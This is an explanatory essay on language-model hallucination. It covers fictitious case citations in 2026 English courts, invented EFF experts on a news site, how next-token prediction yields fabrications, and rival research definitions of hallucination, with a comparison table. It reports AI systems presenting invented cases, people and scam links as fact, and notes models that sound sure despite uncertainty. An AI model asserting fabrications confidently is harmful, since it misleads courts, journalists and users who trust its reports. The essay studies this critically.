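# Hallucination in language models: what it is, how it is measured, and how it differs from fiction

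## How a language model comes to write a name that names nothing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that generate text. A hallucination is plausible model output that is presented as true but is false or unsupported. Some hallucinations contain a wrong date or dosage. Others, called fabrications, present a nonexistent person, book, court case or event as real.

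People wrote names for non-existent things long before computers did. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote about Sherlock Holmes, and nineteenth-century astronomers wrote about Vulcan, a planet they believed orbited the sun inside Mercury's orbit. Neither Holmes nor Vulcan exists, but only the astronomers were mistaken. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what such names mean. It is not obvious which of these cases a language model's fabrications most resemble.

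### Two cases from 2026

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In October 2026 the High Court in England heard a challenge to its decision to continue prosecuting a child. The senior prosecutor who compiled the written record of that decision relied in three places on a 2024 precedent called *R v J*, which does not exist. Both sides accepted this, according to a passage from the judgment quoted in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026). The prosecutor said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision of 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record could not be found in that case either. The judges found the episode "unsatisfactory" but irrelevant to the outcome, because the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law.

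Nobody has shown that a language model invented *R v J*. Rose reports that the judges did not explain where the name had come from. The prosecutor says she simply got the name of a real case wrong.

Suspicion falls on AI partly because the same organisation, the CPS, had admitted three months earlier that two other false citations had likely come from AI. Sweeting (2026), in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, a High Court judgment on two extradition appeals, recorded that the CPS had relied on *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, each cited with a year, court and serial number. Neither case exists. A barrister on the CPS side repeated both citations in a second document. The appellants' lawyers later searched the usual databases and found neither case, and the CPS's own junior barrister had also failed to find them shortly before. The CPS then told the court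 about the likely use of AI, and said that the critical failing lay with the lawyer who had not checked the citations. There is no such admission, even a hedged one, for *R v J*. The same caution applies to running totals. The barrister Matthew Lee's British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 cases by late October, but that count includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

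The other case involves invented staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American organisation that campaigns for civil liberties online. Journalists often quote its staff. Richman (2026), in *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, reported that within two months a site called News-USA Today had quoted Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen as EFF experts. EFF employs none of them. It tried the contacts listed on the site and got no reply. The site then ran a story quoting another invented person, "Jared Cohen", as EFF's executive director.

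EFF did not claim to know how the names arose, although its headline used the word "hallucinating". It wrote of "hallucinating or fabricating", and objected to made-up identities "whether or not they're using AI". A person could have invented all six names. The evidence that AI was involved is firmer for the technology site WinBuzzer. In September 2025 EFF described bogus quotations there, and the site's editor-in-chief, when asked, blamed "AI slop" and said that he used AI tools for research and citations.

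### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or a few digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. This is next-token prediction. The software around the model picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

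P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The probabilities come from training, and the first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers run the model on an enormous body of text and compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty.

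Training applies the same calculation to a law report and a detective novel, and the penalty for a poor prediction contains no term for truth. Models still learn facts, because accurate accounts of the world tend to agree with one another, and a model that has absorbed the facts predicts such accounts better. This is why models get so much right, far more than they would by chance.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses sample conversations and rewards from human raters, other models or automatic checks. They can also reward abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. Post-training works by shifting the probabilities of the tokens the model might write next. The model writes "I don't know" token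 by token, just as it writes an answer, and only if those tokens are likely enough at that point.

When a language model is in use, it continues a prompt made up of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Many products add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and puts the passages it finds into the prompt, so that the model can copy real names from them and the user has links to check.

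Retrieval helps, but the model still has to predict the answer from the retrieved passages. Moody, Bode and Masnick describe one failure of this sort on the blog Techdirt, from a case before the Regional Court of Munich. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. Retrieval can also fetch an invention that has already been published. A search for EFF's opinion on a new law might return an article from News-USA Today, and the prompt would then include the invented "Sarah Chen" just as it would a real expert.

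### Why a real name and an invented one come out alike

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for High Court cases that follow *Pilecki v Poland*, the House of Lords decision at issue in the extradition appeals. One real candidate is *Horbacz v Poland*, 2019 EWHC 1071 (Admin), which a district judge cited in one of those appeals. The invented case *Jeziorski v Poland* came with the reference 2019 EWHC 3885 (Admin).

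The model can produce either citation in the same way. After the words "such as", a surname is likely, especially a Polish one in an extradition case about Poland. A "v", the country, the year, the abbreviation for the court and a number follow. If the training text mentioned *Horbacz* often enough, the model will give most of the probability to the digits 1071 once the name and year are in place. But if the software has drawn a surname that fits the pattern and belongs to no such case, there was no correct number to learn. The probability may then be spread thinly over hundreds of numbers, but the software still draws one, and a reader sees 3885 printed in the same form as 1071.

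This is a reconstruction of how such a citation can arise. Sweeting did not record which tool the CPS lawyer used or what anyone typed into it.

A model follows the same steps to write a real name and an invented one, but the probabilities it computes may be concentrated on a few continuations for the real name and spread over many for the invented one. The model's internal state may also differ, so researchers look there for signs that a name is unfamiliar. The basic procedure has no step that checks whether the name refers to anything. Developers can add one by giving the model a search tool and instructing it to look up every citation, but the check's reliability depends on the quality of the search and how well the model uses the results. How often fabrications get through depends heavily on the model and on what people ask it.

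### Names, referents and assertions

A name is an expression that purports to stand for one particular thing, called its referent. The referent of "Corynne McSherry" is a woman who works at EFF. A name can have a referent even when hardly anyone knows who or what it is. The child in the October case appears in public documents only as "LYC", the initials MacDonald (2026) uses in *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)*, but "LYC" still refers to a real child. The "J" in the 2024 *R v J* looks like the same kind of name but has no referent.

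An empty name refers to nothing, or at least to nothing of the kind it is supposed to refer to. In June 2025 the Arabian Post, a news site, quoted a "Linh Nguyen", described as a privacy advocate at EFF. Nobody at EFF could remember such a colleague, and a search of the digital privacy field found no one by that name. The name, as the article used it, is almost certainly empty. Some doubt remains because the evidence that something does not exist is usually a search that found nothing.

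The qualifier "as that article used it" is needed because a name is empty only in a particular use. Many people are called Linh Nguyen or Sarah Chen, and the House of Lords decided a case called *R v J* in 2004, but these names are empty when they are supposed to pick out an EFF expert or a 2024 precedent that does not exist. It can be hard to tell whether a use is empty. For example, a well-known Jared Cohen founded the Google unit now called Jigsaw, but he has never run EFF. Whether News-USA Today's "Jared Cohen" referred to nobody, or to him with a false job attached, depends on how a name gets its referent.

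False statements about real people differ from statements about invented ones. WinBuzzer credited McSherry, a real person, with an article that did not exist. This was also a fabrication, but of a work rather than a person.

The last basic notion is assertion. To assert something is to put it forward as true and so become answerable for it. When the CPS cited *Vlad v Romania* in its written submissions, it asserted that a court had decided such a case. Sweeting used the same name to assert, correctly, that no such case exists. A writer can therefore use an empty name without asserting that it refers to anything, and can even use it to deny that it does. An actor who says "I have killed the king" on stage is not asserting that he has killed a king.

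### One sentence in five settings

Take a historian, Dorothea Wexcombe, and her book *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*. Both are inventions. (If some real Dorothea Wexcombe is alive somewhere, she is not the person meant.) An invented book is no far-fetched example: the Chicago Sun-Times apologised in May 2025 for an AI-generated list of summer reading on which, as EFF recounted, 10 of the 15 titles and descriptions were false or made up. Now take one sentence about her:

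*Dorothea Wexcombe showed in The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck that salt paid for the city's walls.*

It could turn up in any of these settings.

1. A user asks a model for a short story about a lonely archivist. Halfway through the story, the narrator's account of the archivist's reading includes the sentence.
2. A user who is writing an essay asks a model who worked out how medieval Lübeck paid for its fortifications. The model answers with the sentence.
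3. A student has no source for a claim in his thesis. He makes up a scholar and a title, knowing perfectly well that there is no such person, and writes the sentence to deceive his examiner.
4. A historian goes through a dead colleague's papers and finds an unsigned typescript about salt tolls in a folder with a barely legible label. She reads the label as an author and a title, concludes in good faith that a Dorothea Wexcombe wrote a book, and puts the sentence in a footnote. In fact the colleague wrote the typescript himself and the label is a shelf mark.
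5. A user asks a model, "What did Dorothea Wexcombe show in *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*?" Perhaps he found the name in a faulty bibliography, or perhaps he made it up as a test. The model answers with the sentence. The name came from the user, and the model supplied only the part about salt and walls.

The sentence has the same words in all five cases, and neither the historian nor the book exists in any of them. The wording and the facts about Lübeck scholarship therefore can't distinguish the story, the lie and the model's answer from one another. Yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. A reader of the short story who goes to a library to look for the book has misunderstood the story, while the essay writer who does so is being sensible.

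The obvious difference between the student and the historian is that he knew there was no Wexcombe, while she believed there was. This distinction may not carry over to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model knows or believes things in the required sense. The same model can also write both a short story and a factual answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. If one is fiction and the other a fabrication, the difference has to lie in something beyond that procedure: what the user asked for, the text around the sentence, how people are entitled to take it, or some state inside the model that the printed words do not reveal.

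## How researchers define hallucination

Definitions of hallucination differ mostly in what they compare a model's output with. Early researchers compared it with the text the model had to translate or summarise, while later researchers compared it with facts about the world or with the model's training data. An output's reference world is the body of facts, real or stipulated, that someone uses to judge it true or false. Whether the sentence about Dorothea Wexcombe is a hallucination depends on which reference world we use.

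### From stray translations to false statements

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision. Researchers there first used it in a positive sense, for software that filled in plausible detail in a blurred or damaged picture, as it was meant to do. They later used it for errors too, such as a caption that mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

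In machine translation, hallucination also meant an error. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". In an example from Ji and colleagues, a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday is mistranslated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore". Comparing the translation with the source reveals the error, whether or not Michael really went. A translation of a lie or a novel can also be faithful to its source, so fiction poses no problem for this kind of definition.

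In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a stretch of words that the input document did not support. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four written by different models and one that the journalist had written as the article's introduction. Three trained annotators then marked the unsupported words. Counting only words that all three marked, between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' sentences.

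The journalists had presumably not made anything up. Their introductions often included true background that the articles did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues therefore ran a second check on the models' hallucinated summaries, letting annotators consult Wikipedia and Google. Over 90% of what the models had added from outside the documents was wrong.

In one example from Maynez and colleagues, a model summarised an article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London. The summary was about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and his bid to become Labour's candidate in 2016. The year was correct, although the article did not give it, but there has never been a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. Both details are hallucinations by their definition, but only the name is a fabrication. Maynez and colleagues concluded that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they are true and improve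 it. They also remarked that open-ended generation, which includes story writing, "requires the model to hallucinate text". In this usage, a hallucination is anything that did not come from the source, which includes nearly all of a short story.

Maynez and colleagues split hallucinations into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document, as when a model called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a former mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in the document, such as "2016" and "Goldwin". Ji and colleagues' survey defines the terms a little differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. If a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a source mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19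 vaccine but does not mention China, a summary that places trials in China contains an extrinsic hallucination, which may well be true.

Ji and colleagues' general definition of hallucination as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" became the standard one. They also distinguished two terms that people had used loosely, faithfulness (agreement with a supplied source) and factuality (agreement with the world). For example, a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper article's errors is faithful but not factual.

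The distinction works well when the model is given a source, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually supplies only the question. Ji and colleagues noted that question-answering researchers treated world knowledge as the source, so an unfaithful answer was one that was false.

As chatbots spread, this became the usual case, and Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) reorganized the classification around it in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their factuality hallucinations include contradictions of known facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, and "factual fabrication", claims that nobody can verify against established knowledge. In their example of fabrication, a model asked about the Eiffel Tower's effect on the environment answers that its construction wiped out the Parisian tiger, an animal that no evidence suggests ever existed.

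Their faithfulness hallucinations are departures from the user's instructions, from a supplied text or from the model's own reasoning. This category is broad. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The model has failed to follow instructions, but its reply is true, and calling it a hallucination seems a stretch. Even so, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the two-way split.

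### "Extrinsic" with a different meaning

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes the meaning of the second. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, much as before, but an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues treat factuality, or agreement with the world, as a separate problem, and they criticise Huang and colleagues for conflating it with hallucination.

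They illustrate this with three examples. In the first, a user asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data stop in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since the Paris Games have taken place, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In the second, the user supplies a document that wrongly places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where the document says they were held. The model answers Paris, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were in Paris. In the third, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. This is an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it.

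Bang and colleagues made the change for a practical reason, which is that the two problems have different remedies. Having a model abstain when its confidence is low reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply missing facts. They openly accept that, under their definition, text with support anywhere in the training data is not a hallucination. If a model trained on the News-USA Today articles repeats their claim that Sarah Chen is an expert at EFF, it has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. This captures a real difference between inventing a person and repeating someone else's invention.

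Outsiders can seldom look up what a commercial model was trained on, so Bang and colleagues write their test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have seen it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this "a documented approximation".

Anyone comparing figures for "extrinsic hallucination" therefore has to check which sense the researchers used. Some surveys mix the senses. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes "extrinsic" as "inconsistent with training data or reality". The Tokyo answer is an extrinsic hallucination by one of those two standards but not by the other.

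### Acceptable answers and confident ones

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a response outside the set of correct or acceptable responses to a query. The paper calls the responses in this set "canonical" and writes the set as F(q), where q is the query.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination then depends on which answers someone has put into the set. If "I don't know" is not in it, an honest abstention is a hallucination. Li and colleagues point out that the formula, taken literally, also counts a correct answer in unexpected words as a hallucination, because it compares strings of text and not meanings. For a request to write a short story, F(q) would have to contain every acceptable story. Cossio reports an even stricter definition, from mathematical work on whether hallucination is avoidable, in which a function assigns each input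 only one correct output. That definition suits arithmetic but not fiction, since a request for a story about a lonely archivist has no single correct response.

Li and colleagues add a category that most other definitions lack. In a "procedural hallucination", every statement is true, but nothing in the training data supports any of them. For example, a model might write that salt paid for Lübeck's walls and be right, despite having no basis for the claim. There is some reason to count this as hallucination, since a source that is right only by luck is unreliable.

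Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident incorrectness. A wrong answer hedged with "I am not sure, but maybe" is less dangerous because it warns the reader. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

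To apply their definition, Kim and colleagues put each question to the model in many equivalent versions, changing the wording, the instructions and the settings that control randomness. If the model's original answer is wrong but it answers at least one version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. (The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah.) If the model gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a confabulation. If it answers no version correctly but admits uncertainty on at least one, they count the case as uncertainty rather than hallucination.

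Under that last rule, a model is not hallucinating if it confidently cites Wexcombe to the essay writer and admits that it does not know only when a tester adds the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know". This is odd, because the essay writer received an invention and no warning. The labels describe how a model handles a question across many prompts, which is useful to someone trying to repair the model but less suited to a reader who wants to know what is wrong with a single answer.

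### A clause that leaves out fiction

Unlike most of these definitions, one in *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses fiction. The researchers trained a set of language models, called HAD, to find hallucinations in other models' output, name the type and correct the error. They distinguish 11 types. Two fall under fact fabrication, which they define as unverifiable content with no basis in real-world knowledge, "excluding artistic or creative fiction". The first, "fabricated entity", covers invented things. In their example, a model says tropical seas are turquoise because of the Sapphire Lattice, a network of underwater crystals. The second, "fictional attribution", covers made-up information about real things, such as an invented quotation.

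The clause about fiction works in easy cases. For example, the Sapphire Lattice would not count as a hallucination in a fantasy novel. But applying the clause requires first deciding which texts are fiction, and the definition includes no test for that.

Xu and colleagues use the task to decide whether invented content counts as hallucination. Their data include story and poem writing as well as question answering, and they judged by hand which types of hallucination could occur in each dataset. Their guidelines allow an annotator to mark a fabricated entity only where "the task requires factual accuracy based on real world knowledge". The researchers therefore separate fiction from fabrication before anyone looks at the output, by deciding which datasets require accuracy.

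This is reasonable for datasets, which come with labels, but conversations often have none. A user may ask for a bedtime story that teaches real facts about volcanoes, or for a historical novel with an accurate afterword, so that the need for accuracy changes from one paragraph to the next. Asking whether a text is about fiction doesn't help either, because a question about a novel can still require an accurate answer. In another example from Xu and colleagues, a model is asked whom Mr. Jones represents in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. It answers Tsar Nicholas II, and invents secret negotiations with the British government.

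The clause is also easy to leave out. When Xu and colleagues compared HAD with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, they gave those models a written description of each type of hallucination. The description of a fabricated entity includes "invented concepts, names, or objects" and makes no exception for fiction. A model that followed it literally would flag the invented characters in a short story.

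Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, try to distinguish hallucination from creativity by intention. Creativity, they write, is deliberate and serves a goal, whereas neither the designer nor the user usually intends a hallucination. They admit a "gray zone", because people sometimes value hallucinated output when they want ideas. This criterion is more informative than a bare exception for fiction, but it sorts some cases badly. If the student with no source for his thesis had asked a model to make one up, he would have intended the result and it would have served his goal, but his examiner would be unlikely to call it creative writing.

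### The definition of Liu and colleagues

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (first posted in December 2025, revised in June 2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that researchers disagree because each definition relies on an unstated standard of truth. They propose a general definition with four components that requires everyone to state the standard they use.

- **W**, the reference world model, represents what is true. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R), where S is a set of possible states of the world, H a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R a set of rules about which combinations of state and history are admissible. In practice W can be a document, a database, a chessboard with the rules of chess, or the facts of the real world.
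- **V**, the view function, picks out the part of W that is relevant to an input x, so that V(W, x) ⊆ S × H. In their examples this is the part that the model can see.
- **P**, the conflict policy, settles which source wins when sources disagree, for example "the document overrides the model's memory".
- **T**, the truth function, assigns a value to each claim c, given the other choices: T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}.

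Let y be the model's output and C(y) the set of atomic claims that it expresses, meaning its separate factual assertions. Then

y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false.

A single false claim makes an output a hallucination, however many true claims surround it. A claim with the value "unknown" doesn't count as false. The definition doesn't depend on the view V, which is the information available to the model, so a model can hallucinate about something it had no way to see. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination even though the model had no documents to consult. V does help to diagnose why a model hallucinated.

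The older definitions are special cases of this one, given suitable choices of W and P. If W is a news article and nothing can override it under P, the result is close to faithfulness in summarisation. If W is the real world, the result is factuality. The definition also covers models that act. When an agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm" and "Cancel", W is the page, and the claim that there is a Submit button is false.

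### Sherlock Holmes and Freedonia

Two of their examples involve fiction. In the first, a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers who study summarisation might call this a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage, while those who study general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

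They use the case to motivate their definition but do not apply the definition to it. The result depends on W. If W is the world as the passage describes it, and P gives the passage priority, then the claim that Holmes has no address is false and the reply is a hallucination. If W is the real world, both of the model's claims are true and there is no hallucination. The answer "221B Baker Street" is true according to the passage, but wrong about the real world if the user wanted the address of a living person.

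In the more complicated Freedonia example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The software retrieves an encyclopaedia entry describing Freedonia as a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people.

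Here W consists of the retrieved documents and general knowledge. P gives the documents priority over the model's memory and the rest of the prompt, including the user's statement about the east coast. Liu and colleagues mark as false the claim about the capital and the claim that Freedstadt lies on the coast. They mark the population claim "unknown", explaining that Freedonia is fictional but its population in the fictional world is unknown. Because at least one claim is false, the output counts as a hallucination.

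The verdict on the population is inconsistent with the other two. The claim about the capital is false because there is no such country. By the same reasoning, the claim about two million Freedonians is also false. Liu and colleagues reach "unknown" only by switching the reference world W from the real world to the world of the film. But then the film should also be the reference world for the capital, and the lack of a real capital would not refute that claim.

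This can change the overall verdict. Suppose the model had written only that Freedonia has two million people. If that claim were marked "unknown", it would not count as a hallucination, even though the model would have presented an invented figure for an invented country as a fact.

### Five settings, one definition

Whether the sentence about Wexcombe is a hallucination depends on these choices. When a model writes it to help with an essay, the obvious W is the real world. No historian called Dorothea Wexcombe wrote a book called *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*, so the model hallucinates.

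One remaining question is how to divide the sentence into claims, which Liu and colleagues leave to whoever designs the evaluation. If an evaluator extracts only the claim that salt paid for the walls, and that claim is true, they will miss the invented historian.

The other is what to do when W does not settle whether a claim is true. If a library catalogue does not list *The Toll-Keepers of Lübeck*, the claim that the book exists is false only if the catalogue is complete. Otherwise the value is "unknown", and the formula finds no hallucination. In several examples, Liu and colleagues include completeness in the rules R, stating that the article describes the events completely, the Nobel records determine every winner, or the web page has exactly the buttons in its code. Nobody has a complete list of everything written about medieval Lübeck. This matters particularly for fabrication, because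 Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both define fabricated claims as ones that nobody can verify. To cover invented books, the formula needs another rule, such as "treat a book as non-existent if a thorough search does not find it".

For the short story, the natural choice of W is the world of the story, although that world does not exist until the model writes it. When the model first mentions Wexcombe, nothing in the user's request makes the claim true or false, so its value is "unknown" and the model does not hallucinate. From then on, the earlier text can count as part of the history in H. If a later page says that Wexcombe never wrote a book, the model has contradicted the story's own facts. These results seem right. If W were the real world, the story would be full of falsehoods from its first page.

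The definition separates fiction from hallucination only once someone has chosen the reference world, W, and it doesn't specify who chooses. Liu and colleagues tell designers of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, to specify W, V and P, and they ask developers to make clear what the reference world is in their products. They concede that W will usually be a limited source for a particular task, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and that conflict policies can be subjective. Their advice is good for benchmarks, but in an ordinary conversation no one specifies W. The user who requested a story has the story's world in mind, while a stranger who finds the same paragraph on a website, without the request, will probably take it to be about the real world. The definition cannot explain what entitles a reader to take a text as fiction, because that is a question about fiction.

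When a user mentions Wexcombe in a question, whether the model's answer counts as a hallucination depends on P, which sets whether the real world or the user's words take priority. If the real world overrides the user's assumption that Wexcombe exists, the answer is false. If the user's words take priority, Wexcombe exists within the conversation, what she showed is unknown, and there is no hallucination. A user who is planning a novel may want the second policy.

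### False outputs or false beliefs

The student's lie shows a tension in the paper. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate "internal" world modelling, limited to errors that reflect incorrect beliefs about the reference world. They distinguish it from planning errors, where a model has the facts right but acts badly, and from incentive errors, where a model "may know it is uncertain" but training has taught it to sound sure. By this account, if both were language models, the historian who misread a label would be hallucinating, but the student would not, because he knows that there is no Wexcombe.

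The formal definition has no such limit. It refers to the claims in the output and to W, but to nothing inside the model, so a false sentence counts as a hallucination even if the model in some sense "knows" it is false. Liu and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a model could have "an excellent latent world model and still hallucinate" through overconfident statements.

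The formal version and the version about beliefs cannot both be the definition of hallucination. The formal version is easier to apply because readers can see the output but cannot inspect the model's beliefs, if it has any. The version about beliefs is closer to the ordinary distinction between a mistake and a lie, but applying it requires evidence about what the model represents internally. The simplest option would be to keep the formal version and treat an incorrect internal representation as one possible cause of hallucination among several.

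### Replies to rival views

Liu and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that hallucination is really a problem of calibration: models guess when they should abstain, in part because developers' tests give no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues agree that abstention helps, but argue that the model still lacks the knowledge it needs. A well-calibrated agent that has failed to register a Submit button may admit that it is unsure how to go on, but it still fails the task. This is true but does little to answer the objection, because an agent that makes no false claim does not hallucinate by their own formula. Calibration therefore prevents the hallucination, even if it doesn't make the agent useful.

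The second objection is that better access to information would cure hallucination. Liu and colleagues reply that retrieval works by enlarging V, and that a model can still misread what it retrieves or fail to resolve a conflict between sources. Retrieval also helps little when the answer has to be inferred, as with their example of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, which no document about the actual world settles directly. This is their strongest reply, and the Freedonia example supports it, because the model was given the right entry and still answered wrongly.

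The last objection is that engineers in each field already have methods that work, so they don't need a common definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a shared framework explains why a method succeeds in one field and fails in another. Retrieval helps with factual questions, where the reference world W consists of documents, but helps much less with running code, where W is the state of a program. A model can likewise improve at faithful summaries and get worse at facts, because the two tests use different reference worlds. Liu and colleagues argue for the framework's usefulness but report no experiment in which it predicted such a result in advance. A more modest version of the claim holds up well, which is that two hallucination rates are comparable only if the researchers used similar reference worlds.

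### The definitions side by side

The table applies the main definitions to the sentence about Wexcombe. These definitions are for models, so the table treats the student's lie as that of a model whose internal state marks the name as invented, and the historian's mistake as that of a model with the dead colleague's papers in its prompt. It assumes that Wexcombe appears nowhere in the training data. "No verdict" means that the case lacks something the definition requires.

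| Definition | Short story | Answer for an essay | Student's lie | Historian's mistake | Name supplied by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues: unsupported by the document | Yes, and unavoidable | No verdict: no document | No verdict: no document | Yes, intrinsic | No verdict: no document |
| Ji and colleagues: nonsensical or unfaithful to the source | No verdict: no source | Yes, if world knowledge is the source | No verdict: no source | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, if world knowledge is the source |
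| Huang and colleagues: conflicts with facts or input, or unverifiable | Unclear: no exception for fiction | Yes, factual fabrication | Yes, factual fabrication | Yes, conflicts with the papers | Yes, factual fabrication |
| Bang and colleagues: inconsistent with training data or input | Yes, if read literally | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic |
| Xu and colleagues: 11 types, creative fiction excluded from fabrication | No | Yes, fabricated entity | Yes, fabricated entity | Yes, contradicts the input | Yes, but the model did not introduce the entity |
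| Li and colleagues: outside the set of acceptable responses | No, if the set includes such stories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues: confident and incorrect | No verdict: no correct answer | Yes, unless another version of the question brings out doubt | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Liu and colleagues: at least one claim false under T | Depends on W | Yes, if W settles which books exist | Yes by the formula, no by the account of beliefs | Yes | Depends on P |

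## Whether it is lying, bullshit, confabulation or plain error

Machine-learning researchers mostly define hallucination by comparing an output with a document or with the facts. In ordinary English, "hallucinate", "lie" and "bullshit" also describe a person's state of mind. Philosophers and journalists disagree about which of these words, if any, suits a chatbot's false statements. Their disagreement matters for fiction too, because a novelist and a liar can both write a sentence they know is false.

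### Experiences without an object

In psychology, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a sensory stimulus, according to a definition quoted in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024). Such a hallucination requires a conscious experience but not a false belief. For example, a widow who hears her dead husband's voice may know that he isn't there.

There is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Pantsar and Fabry add that producing language is a kind of action, whereas hallucinating happens in perception. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, notes that a model's false outputs do not, so far, correspond to any mental state or subjective experience.

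The Fata Morgana in Šekrst's title is a mirage in which layers of warm and cold air bend light, so that a distant ship looks stretched or seems to float above the horizon. Strictly speaking, this is an illusion and not a hallucination, because the ship is real and a camera would record the same distorted image. A language model that misreports a document in its prompt is loosely comparable to a person experiencing an illusion, because the document exists, while a model that invents a court case is closer to a person hallucinating.

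Šekrst also considers a view on which humans and machines are more alike. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls ordinary perception a "controlled hallucination" because the brain constructs a useful model of the world rather than simply receiving a copy. Šekrst suggests that a language model's outputs might be a similar adaptation to its data. *On Chat AI and BS*, a column in KMWorld, goes further and compares a language model to someone who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that sometimes has them. On this view every output is a hallucination, though most happen to be true, so the word doesn't help distinguish false outputs from true ones.

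### Lies, bullshit, confabulations and errors

Philosophers traditionally define lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Augustine at one point counted every knowing falsehood as a lie, which would make comedians and novelists liars. Requiring an intention to deceive excludes them. The statement need not be false. If I think a shop is closed and tell you it is open, I have lied even if it has just opened.

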